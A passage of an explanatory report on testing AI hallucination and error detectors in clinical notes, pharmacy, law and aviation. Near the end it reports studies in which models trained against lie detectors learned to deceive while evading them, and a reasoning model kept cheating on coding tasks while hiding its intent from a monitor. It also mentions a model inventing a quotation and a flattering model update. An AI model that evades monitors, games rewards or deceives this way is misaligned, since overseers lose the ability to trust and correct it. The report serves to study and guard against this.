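With a failure rate of 2%, there were few failures to prevent. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving, from 2% to 1%, and the result makes a benefit that large unlikely. Their adjusted estimate corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. If clinicians differ as much as the trial assumed, a study would need about 40,000 patients to have a good chance of detecting a 23% fall in the odds of failure. Hospital admissions and deaths affected 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* puts the number of patients needed to study those outcomes at potentially more than 100,000.

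Many of the patients would also have recovered whatever the clinician did. About 60% had a fever or an infection, and Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, points out that much of primary care deals with illnesses that resolve without treatment. Stopping an unnecessary antibiotic is better care, but a patient with a cold recovers with or without it.

The trial may even have counted some good care as failure. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were reacting to whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. The trial counted a return visit with unresolved symptoms as a treatment failure, so rightly refusing an antibiotic could have added to a clinician's recorded failures.

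Two weeks is also too short for some benefits to appear. NPR describes a four-month-old boy whose clinician, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. A yellow alert about his heart rate led her to listen to his chest, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital heart defect. If she had missed it, the boy might well have seemed fine on day 14. Longer follow-up wouldn't have shown a benefit for high blood pressure, though. Clinicians with AI Consult newly diagnosed it in 4.7% of eligible adults, compared with 5.5% in the control group, and were no more likely to start treatment.

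The trial also used no incentives or enforcement, although the 2025 study had suggested that clinicians needed coaching before they responded to the alerts. Some clinicians may have kept the habits they had learned that spring. Some in the control group had probably used an earlier version of AI Consult and may have learned from it, which could also have reduced the difference between the groups.

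The remaining possibility is that AI Consult improved the notes more than the care. Clinicians could copy its suggestions into the record, which would raise the ratings even if the patient got the same treatment. When the researchers looked at particular decisions, such as whether a feverish patient received the right antibiotic or a malnourished child was referred to a nutritionist, they found no clear differences. But some of those comparisons were small, and some prescriptions seem to have changed. Spending on antibiotics was $0.15 lower per patient in the AI group, more than the $0.04 it cost to run the model, though the researchers made that comparison only after the trial.

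These results are consistent with either a modest benefit or none. Most plausibly, AI Consult improved some decisions, but few of those affected whether a patient was better two weeks later. A trial among sicker patients, with the coaching that Penda used in 2025, would be more likely to detect a benefit.

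## Error warnings in pharmacy, law and aviation

In the Kenyan trial, clinicians often followed only part of a good warning. Pharmacists, lawyers and pilots also use software that reports a possible error and leaves them to decide how to respond. In some of these cases, a warning is nearly enough by itself, mainly because the right response is easy to find.

### Medication directions at Amazon Pharmacy

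At Amazon Pharmacy, a technician rewrites the prescriber's instructions in plain language and a pharmacist checks the result. If the pharmacist finds an error and sends the instructions back before the drug goes out, the pharmacy records a near miss. Small errors can be serious. For example, if a label says to take methotrexate daily instead of weekly, the drug can kill the patient.

Pais, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, describe MEDIC, a system that drafts medication directions and is unrelated to M42's evaluation framework of the same name. A small language model picks out the dose, route, frequency and other parts of the instruction, and ordinary code assembles them into a sentence using a drug database. The program stops without producing a draft if any of five checks fails, for example if the instruction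 gives no frequency, or if the model extracts the verb "apply" for a drug that the database lists as a tablet.

The checks stopped about 20% of drafts, a figure the researchers rounded to protect Amazon's confidential data. When a draft is stopped, the technician writes the direction without one. Technicians already do this work and a pharmacist checks it, so withholding a draft is far less of a problem here than when nobody is available to take over.

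The researchers compared MEDIC with a language model trained on 1.5 million past directions, which always produced a draft. Where both produced drafts, the language model made about 58 errors for every 100 by MEDIC. It made about 93 more on the prescriptions MEDIC declined, so across all 1,200 test prescriptions it made about 151 errors for every 100 by MEDIC. Its confidence scores stayed high on the prescriptions it got wrong. The comparison somewhat favours MEDIC because it doesn't count the errors technicians make when they write the declined directions themselves.

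MEDIC also flags technicians' errors. If the prescriber wrote "one tablet" and the technician types "two tablets", a warning appears while the technician is still typing. The correct dose is in the prescription, so the technician can fix the error in seconds. In a test on 795 past near misses, the software flagged 95.1%. Pharmacists had caught all 795 errors, so the test can't measure how many correct directions the software would flag or how well it finds errors that pharmacists miss.

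When Amazon Pharmacy replaced its older drafting software with MEDIC, near misses involving directions fell by 33% (95% interval 26% to 40%). This was a before-and-after comparison, and MEDIC introduced its drafts and flags together, so the flags' share of the improvement is unknown. Near misses can fall because technicians make fewer errors or because pharmacists catch fewer. The study didn't measure errors that reached patients. In a commentary on the study, *Using AI to improve medication safety*, Westbrook, Wabe and Raban (2024) argue that reducing those errors will take interventions that go further.

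Later research has moved from copying prescriptions to judging them. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model in 16 specialties. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* reports that the model's screening combined with a physician's review found significantly more medication errors than either did alone. These errors are harder to repair than copying errors because the prescription itself may be wrong.

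### Citations to cases that do not exist

In 2023 a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the usual source for how often this happens, is a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. Most entries involve fake citations, but some involve other AI-generated arguments. The database had 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

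The problem of fake citations in court seems to be shrinking. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth, on pace for about 200. He largely credits better AI models and tools. The latest figures could rise as he finds more decisions, and his database misses any fake citation that no court noticed.

Software can easily check whether a citation is invented because the citation gives the volume and page where the court decision should be. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free service that compares citations with more than 18 million in the CourtListener database and flags those it can't find.

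The repair is usually simple too. The lawyer can delete the citation or replace it with a real case that supports the same point. Deleting an invented case removes no true information, whereas deleting "amiodarone" from a clinical note that should say "amlodipine" still leaves the correct drug missing. If no real case supports the point, the lawyer has to drop the argument as well.

Lawyers can still get a correction wrong. In one incident that Masnick describes in *ai hallucinations*, a collection of Techdirt posts, lawyers caught citing fake cases filed a corrected brief that cited more fake cases.

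A flag can also be wrong, because an incomplete database may lack a real citation. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) included 132 correct citations that CourtListener's lookup couldn't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as hallucinations. GPT-5 flagged only 25%, because it often searched elsewhere before deciding. A lawyer with a subscription to a commercial database can quickly check whether a flagged citation is real, but people who represent themselves, who account for most of Charlotin's cases, often can't.

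Liu and colleagues tested AI citation checkers on excerpts from real legal briefs, with errors inserted into half of them, and on AI-written summaries of court rulings. Among the systems that could search for cases, GPT-5 found 84% of the errors, but only 41% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 found 63% of the errors, and 76% of the passages it flagged were wrong.

That 76% would be lower on ordinary briefs, because about a quarter of the citations in the whole collection were wrong. If one in 20 were wrong and the checker's error rates stayed the same, only about a third of Claude Code's flags would be right. That may still be acceptable for citations that might not exist, because each takes little time to look up.

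### Real cases that a brief misdescribes

A brief can also cite a real case for something the court never said. A lookup then finds the case and raises no flag, so someone has to read the decision.

In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) measured how well language models do that reading. Verma took real citations, changed either the case or only the page number, and gave each of 14 model configurations the text at the new location.

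| | Court opinions | Legal briefs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong case from an unrelated document, share caught | 95–100% | 93–100% |
| Right case but wrong page, share caught | 37–61% | 52–83% |
| Correct citations flagged | 4–44% | 5–52% |

The models often accepted a page because it came from the right dispute. In one example, the brief quoted a rule about reading statements in context, but the cited page was about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 approved the citation and attributed an invented sentence to the page. About two thirds of the GPT-5 misses that Verma examined included a false assurance of this kind. A lawyer who read only the model's explanation would be more confident in a bad citation.

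Telling the models to check the exact page and any quoted words helped them catch more errors, but it also made them flag more correct citations. GPT-4.1 caught 66% of wrong pages in court opinions, up from 38%, and flagged 23% of correct citations, up from 11%.

A wrong page number is usually a minor error, and a lawyer can often correct it by searching the decision for the quotation. The test is therefore better evidence of how well models detect errors than of how much harm the errors do. Models can do better when the description of a ruling is wrong. In Liu and colleagues' test, GPT-5 caught 83% of these errors, though weaker models caught only about half.

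Correcting a misdescribed case takes legal judgement, because the lawyer has to work out what the case does support, and an accurate description may not help the client. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case that Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, a lawyer responded to a complaint about fabricated quotations by removing the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases in the brief. A count of edits made in response to warnings would have recorded this as a correction.

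### Ground and collision warnings in aircraft

Ground-proximity warnings, introduced in the 1970s, alert a crew that is about to fly a working aircraft into the ground. According to IATA's *Performance assessment of pilot response to Enhanced Ground Proximity Warning System (EGPWS)* (2019), the crew should apply maximum thrust, disconnect the autopilot, raise the nose and climb until the warning stops and the aircraft is safe. At night or in cloud, they should do this at once, without first working out whether the warning is right.

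Pilots can act on a terrain warning before investigating it because the same manoeuvre is right for almost any hill. The warning doesn't have to identify the hill or the reason the aircraft is near it. An unnecessary climb wastes some fuel and a few minutes, while ignoring a true warning can kill everyone on board.

Collision warnings work in a similar way. When two aircraft get too close, their systems coordinate to tell one crew to climb and the other to descend. Pilots practise the response and must follow the system even if an air traffic controller contradicts it. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, one crew followed the controller's instruction to descend while the other descended as its system instructed. The aircraft collided and 71 people died.

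Early ground-proximity systems gave so many false and unnecessary warnings that pilots came to distrust them, according to IATA. They also used a downward-pointing radar, so a warning about a steep slope ahead could come too late. The enhanced system, introduced in 1996, compares the aircraft's position with a worldwide terrain map and gives crews more time.

It still raised false alarms. In UK flight data from 2005–06, only 12 of 54 warnings of the most serious kind were genuine, according to FlightGlobal's *Nuisance warnings could deter quick response by pilots*. That is a positive predictive value of 22%, slightly worse than the 25% for the invented hallucination detector at the start. The UK regulator worried that false alarms would slow pilots' reactions.

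Many false alarms came from poor data. In records from the manufacturer Honeywell, 44% of one group of terrain alerts occurred because the destination runway wasn't in the aircraft's database. The runway was often missing because the airline hadn't installed the latest update.

Pilots, however, get few warnings of any kind. FlightGlobal cites a figure from the UK regulator of about 26 per million flights and one from Honeywell of up to 60 per million. At those rates, a pilot who makes 500 flights a year would get one warning every 33 to 77 years. Warnings this rare are unlikely to cause alert fatigue, but pilots also can't learn the response on the job, so they have to practise it in training.

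Before the first systems became mandatory, large passenger aircraft had about 3.5 fatal accidents of this type a year, and the number fell to two a year in the mid-1970s, according to NBAA's *Terrain Awareness and Warning Systems (TAWS) Ground Proximity Warning Systems (GPWS)*. NBAA, a US business aviation association, also credits the newer technology with a 98% reduction for airlines over the past two decades, though better navigation and training probably account for some of that. Still, *SE001*, a report on the US rule requiring the enhanced system, cites two studies that found it could have prevented 95–100% of the accidents they analysed.

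The evidence on pilots' responses is weaker. Honeywell measured how quickly crews raised the nose after an alert and found similar times for cautions and more urgent warnings. But it timed only the alerts that pilots responded to, so its data don't show how many they ignored. In business aviation, the head of an NBAA working group describes response rates as "generally quite poor", and terrain accidents involving 38 turbine-powered aircraft killed 114 people between 2017 and 2025. The contrast with airlines suggests that training and enforcement matter as well as the alarm, though business aircraft also fly to different airports and may have different equipment.

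### How clinical notes differ

The table compares these warnings with a flag on an AI-written clinical note.

| Possible error | Cost of checking | Known remedy | Time to act | Who has to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction that differs from the prescription | Seconds | Follow the prescription | Before the drug goes out | Technician, then pharmacist |
| Citation to a case that may not exist | A quick lookup, sometimes a paid search | Delete or replace it | Before filing | Whoever files the document |
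| Real case that may be misdescribed | Reading the decision | Rewrite the point, or drop it | Before filing | Whoever files the document |
| Aircraft close to the ground | None, because the crew acts first | Climb | Seconds | The crew |
| Hallucination in a clinical note | Seconds to a call to the patient | Often none until someone finds the truth | Before anyone relies on the note | Usually the doctor who signs |

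Clinical notes have no safe default response to a warning, as pilots do when they climb. Deleting every flagged drug would remove real drugs along with invented ones. If a placeholder replaced each flagged drug, someone would still have to find out what the patient takes.

The sources are also less complete. A pharmacy technician has the prescription to check against, and a published court decision has a fixed place in a numbered series, but a patient may take a drug that appears in no record.

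Responsibility is the condition a hospital could copy most easily, but assigning it isn't enough. US lawyers have a professional duty to verify their citations, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a new court rule requiring filers to verify that authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Yet Hicks reports that more than 800 of Charlotin's cases involve licensed lawyers. Those cases show that professionals sign documents they haven't checked, but not how often lawyers ignore flags, because the database excludes lawyers who fix a flagged citation before filing.

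In law, opponents also have a reason to look for mistakes. Verma notes that in *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California court declined to award sanctions to the opposing side partly because that side hadn't reported the fabricated citations. Nobody has a similar reason to challenge a clinical note, and a wrong drug can pass from one record to the next for years.

Some flags on clinical text are relatively easy to resolve. If an AI tool answers a doctor's question with a reference that doesn't exist, a lookup can reveal this and the doctor can disregard the reference. If a discharge summary gives a different dose from the prescription, software can show the two side by side. A hospital could start with flags like these, where a doctor needs only seconds to find the right answer.

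## Testing the detector in use and learning from its records

A hospital can find out whether a detector reduces errors in its own notes by running the detector in silent mode, having experts label a random sample of outputs, then showing the flags to a random half of its doctors and counting the errors left in the signed documents.

### Running the detector in silent mode

In silent mode, the detector scores live drafts and records its flags, but doctors don't see them. Penda did this for the clinicians in its control group. The hospital learns how accurate and well calibrated the detector is on the hospital's own text, and how many flags each doctor would get per day. It can also measure the share of errors doctors catch without the detector by comparing the errors in the drafts with those left in the signed notes.

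A model that did well in development can fail completely at this stage. *The silent trial* (2022) describes an AI that looks for blocked kidneys in infants' scans. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in silent mode, no better than guessing. The new patients differed in age and in which kidney was blocked, and the image format had changed. After the team dealt with these problems, the AUROC was 0.85–0.91 in two further silent tests.

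Many silent tests skip the most laborious step, which is checking the outputs against the clinical facts at the site. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covered 75 trials and found that most reported measures such as the AUROC, while far fewer made this check. For a hallucination detector, the check means giving reviewers the pharmacy record and the recording of the visit. If reviewers find a dangerous error in a signed note, they should tell the doctor at once and still count the error as uncorrected.

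### How many unflagged outputs to read

Reviewers who read only flagged outputs can work out the positive predictive value but not the sensitivity, because they never see the errors the detector missed. They need a random sample of both flagged and unflagged outputs, and shouldn't know which is which.

They also have to label both the draft and the signed note, because if a doctor corrects an error after a flag, the signed note is right and the flag looks false. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with models that predict illness. When a warning leads to treatment that works, the predicted illness never appears, and the model seems to have become less accurate.

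If 1% of unflagged outputs contain a serious error, someone who reads 100 of them has a 37% chance of finding none of these errors. The table gives the 95% interval for the true rate when exactly 1% of the sample is wrong.

| Unflagged outputs read | Serious errors found | 95% interval for the true rate | Reading time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.03% to 5.4% | 8 hours |
| 400 | 4 | 0.3% to 2.5% | 33 hours |
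| 1,500 | 15 | 0.6% to 1.6% | 125 hours |
| 6,000 | 60 | 0.8% to 1.3% | 500 hours |

For a margin of about half a percentage point either way, the usual formula gives

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\times0.01\times0.99}{0.005^2}\approx1{,}520$$

That precision matters because there are so many unflagged outputs. Suppose the detector flags 1,000 of 10,000 drafts, and 300 of those contain a serious error. If 1% of the other 9,000 also contain one, the detector missed 90 of the 390 drafts with serious errors, so its sensitivity is 77%. After reading 400 unflagged drafts, the hospital could only estimate the sensitivity as between 57% and 92%. Reading 1,500 would narrow the range to 67–86%, which is probably enough to decide whether to use the detector.

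The hospital can read fewer drafts if it samples more heavily from those that scored just below the threshold. Suppose the 1,000 highest-scoring unflagged drafts contain 60 of the 90 missed errors. If the hospital takes a third of its sample from them and the rest from the other 8,000, a sample of about 1,000 drafts gives as precise an estimate as 1,500 chosen at random, provided that the calculation weights each group by its size.

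Reviewers also make mistakes. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study of AI that extracts quality measures from records, in which human error caused nearly half of the disagreements between the AI and the reviewers. A second reviewer should therefore recheck the disagreements between the detector and the first reviewer, along with some of the agreements. Rechecking only the disagreements can raise the detector's measured accuracy but never lower it.

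### Randomising who sees the flags

Silent mode can't show how doctors will respond to the flags, so the next step is to show them to a random half of the doctors. Randomising individual notes would be easier but could make the detector look more effective than it is. A doctor who sees flags on some notes may read the others less carefully, which would leave more errors in the comparison group.

The main result should be the number of errors in the signed notes, weighted by severity and including any that doctors introduced after a false flag. In the earlier example with 1,000 drafts, doctors left 35 errors without a detector and 24 with one, assuming a correction rate of 0.6. Reviewers would need to read about 3,700 signed notes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

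Reviewers can read less if they first find the errors in the drafts and then check whether doctors left each one in place. The trial would then compare 70% with 48% of errors left in place, which requires about 75 errors per group, or 1,500 drafts. Reviewers would also have to check whether doctors introduced errors into correct statements that the detector had flagged. Both totals need to be larger in practice, because the trial randomises doctors and some doctors check more carefully than others.

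Counts of flags, edits and overrides can be hard to interpret, though hospitals may prefer them because the software records them automatically. The number of flags can fall because the AI writes better notes or because the detector has lost its connection to the pharmacy record. Poursoltan and colleagues point out that few edits may mean the text is accurate or that nobody is reading it closely. A high number of edits can include deletions of true statements. Override rates include both justified and unjustified dismissals, as they do with drug alerts.

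### When to retune, narrow or switch off the detector

The hospital should write its rules before the trial starts, while nobody has a result to defend.

| What the hospital finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| The detector ranks outputs well, but its stated risks are wrong or doctors get too many flags | Recalibrate it and change the threshold |
| Flags lead to repairs for some types of error or note but not for others | Show only the flags that help |
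| The correction rate is clearly below break-even, or signed notes contain more errors with flags than without | Stop showing flags |
| The AI model, its prompt or its sources change | Go back to silent mode and label a new sample |

The correction rate is "clearly" below break-even when its whole 95% interval is below break-even, which in the earlier example was about 38% once handling time was included. If doctors repair 25 of 100 errors that the detector flags, the interval is 17–35%, and the hospital should stop showing flags. If they repair 30, the interval reaches 40%, so the hospital should collect more data or try showing the source passage. It should set the dates of these checks in advance, because someone who looks every week will eventually see a bad result by chance.

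*Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* (2026) recommends considering revalidation after any change to a model, prompt, knowledge source or interface. This is most urgent for a probe, because its weights are fitted to the activations of one network. If the vendor replaces that network, the probe may still produce scores, but they will be meaningless until someone retrains the probe. A source-checking detector can keep working, though the new model may make different mistakes. Hospitals that rent a model should have a contract requiring notice of changes, and can run the same test cases every week to catch unannounced ones.

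A better model can also make the detector unnecessary, because the detector loses most of its value when errors become rare. If the hospital stops showing flags, it has to tell the doctors, who may otherwise assume that notes without flags have no errors. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) found little direct evidence on how organisations monitor and retire models in practice, so these rules are based more on reasoning than on experience.

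### Using flags to prevent later errors

A detector can be worth running even if doctors ignore every flag, because its records can help prevent errors in later notes. Suppose a silent detector shows that telephone consultations account for 20 of the 50 errors in 1,000 drafts, and a change to the prompt prevents half of those 20. Doctors would have caught about three of the ten, so the next 1,000 signed notes contain about seven fewer errors. That compares well with the 11 extra repairs that doctors make at a correction rate of 0.6, and it takes none of their time.

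Comparing two models by their flag rates requires some care. If $f$ is the share of outputs with a flag, the estimated share of outputs with an error is

$$p=\frac{f-(1-Sp)}{Se-(1-Sp)}$$

With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, a flag rate of 13.5% implies an error rate of 5%, and a flag rate of 12.1% implies 3%. A small drop in flags can therefore reflect a large improvement. But if the detector's specificity is 0.91 on the new model's text, a flag rate of 12.1% implies an error rate of 4.4%, an improvement of only 0.6 percentage points instead of 2. So reviewers need to label a sample from each model before the hospital chooses between them.

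In the 2025 CHECK study, the developers learned from their detector which source material to give their model. Asgari and colleagues used clinicians' labels in a similar way that year to compare versions of Tortus AI's note-writing system. By changing the system's prompts and workflow, they brought major errors below the rates that earlier studies had reported for notes written by people.

Flags can also prompt a rollback to the previous version. OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 shows why the trigger should be agreed in advance, although that case involved human testers and flattery, not a detector and hallucinations. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released the update anyway because its other evaluations and user tests looked good, and began to withdraw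 it a few days later.

### Training a model against its detector

Developers can also use flags to train the model. The safer way is to train it on human corrections of the flagged outputs. Rewarding the model whenever the detector raises no flag takes less work, but it rewards errors that the detector misses as well as accurate outputs.

The probes in Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, for example, missed 44% of hallucinations, and a simple penalty for flags would leave errors like those unpunished. A model might then learn to write vaguer claims, leave out facts that are hard to support, or produce activations that the probe scores as safe. The flag rate would fall in each case, and anyone who looked only at that rate would think the training had worked.

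Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested this with lies instead of hallucinations in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They used a lie detector to help label the answers a model learned from. When models learned from answers they generated themselves during training, some learned to evade the detector and gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time. The same method produced honest models when the detector caught enough of the lies or when training kept the model close to its original version. Training on a fixed set of answers kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates.

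In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues report evasion in a more capable model. They penalised a reasoning model when a second model, reading its written reasoning, found plans to cheat. After enough of this training, the model still cheated on coding tasks but no longer wrote down that it intended to.

Training against a detector can work, as it seems to have done for Goodfire, but developers should keep a second detector out of the training and have people label outputs from before and after. If flags fall by half but the errors people find fall by only a tenth, the model has mostly learned to evade the detector. That also makes the first detector less useful for warning doctors, because it misses a larger share of the remaining errors.

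### What US and EU rules ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued new guidance on decision support on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with a revised version on 29 January. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists the guidance as final. The guidance explains which software the agency regards as a medical device, but it isn't binding.

According to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), decision support software is not a device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must display or analyse medical information, and it must support a clinician's decisions without directing them. The clinician must also be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

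The last condition matters most for a flag-only detector. A detector that shows the line from the pharmacy record gives the doctor something to review, while a probe that shows only "82% risk" does not. The FDA also recommends telling the clinician about missing or corrupted data. It considers software for urgent decisions to fail this condition because the clinician has too little time to review anything. A detector that only proofreads notes might not count as decision support, depending on what its maker says it is for.

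The January changes mostly loosened the rules. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, explain that the FDA now plans not to enforce device requirements for some software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate. The two lawyers ask whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety. Under the looser rules, a detector may reach a hospital's doctors without any FDA review, which makes the hospital's own tests more important.

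The EU's AI Act is stricter, but its rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use such a system to monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. If its use may put health or safety at risk, they must also suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*.

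Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone high-risk systems. The duties may change again before then. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* describes a proposal to make the EU's medical device rules the main framework for AI-enabled medical devices. The European Parliament is due to vote on the device reform in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies with a commercial interest in independent checks, warns that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients.

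Being aware of automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* says that an organisational chart doesn't prove oversight, and asks for evidence including a named reviewer, a trigger for intervening and a record of what happened. A hospital that follows the testing steps above would have most of this evidence.

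### Ignored flags and liability

If an error that the detector flagged harms a patient, the log shows that the doctor was warned. In a US malpractice case, the patient would generally still have to show that ignoring the warning fell below the professional standard and caused the harm. The doctor could answer that most of the detector's flags are false, but this might not persuade a jury.

Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) tested a similar situation in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. Mock jurors read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. 50% sided with the patient when an AI had also missed the bleed, compared with 73% when the AI had detected it. The 73% fell to 49% when jurors also learned how often the AI's findings were false. This information made less difference in a second case, about lung cancer.

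A hospital therefore has a legal reason, as well as a medical one, to know its detector's positive predictive value. It should let doctors record in one click why they dismissed a flag, for example "confirmed with patient". The hospital could be at legal risk if it learns from its audits that doctors ignore most true flags and changes nothing. Lawyers may also use the log in a claim against the developer. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers software sold after 9 December 2026 and lets courts order companies to disclose evidence.

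Hospitals can report AI errors to the patient safety organisation ECRI even when nobody was harmed. ECRI extended its Problem Reporting Network to cover these errors in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). The service is free and confidential. ECRI investigates each report, tells the sender what it found and, if it identifies a safety risk, alerts manufacturers, care providers and regulators. Collecting reports nationally can show that an error is a fault in the product, even if a hospital sees it only once.

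ECRI also surveyed 124 people, most of them in charge of quality, safety or compliance. In the past year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% reported an error that reached a patient or affected a decision about care. Another 35% weren't sure whether they had seen a wrong output.
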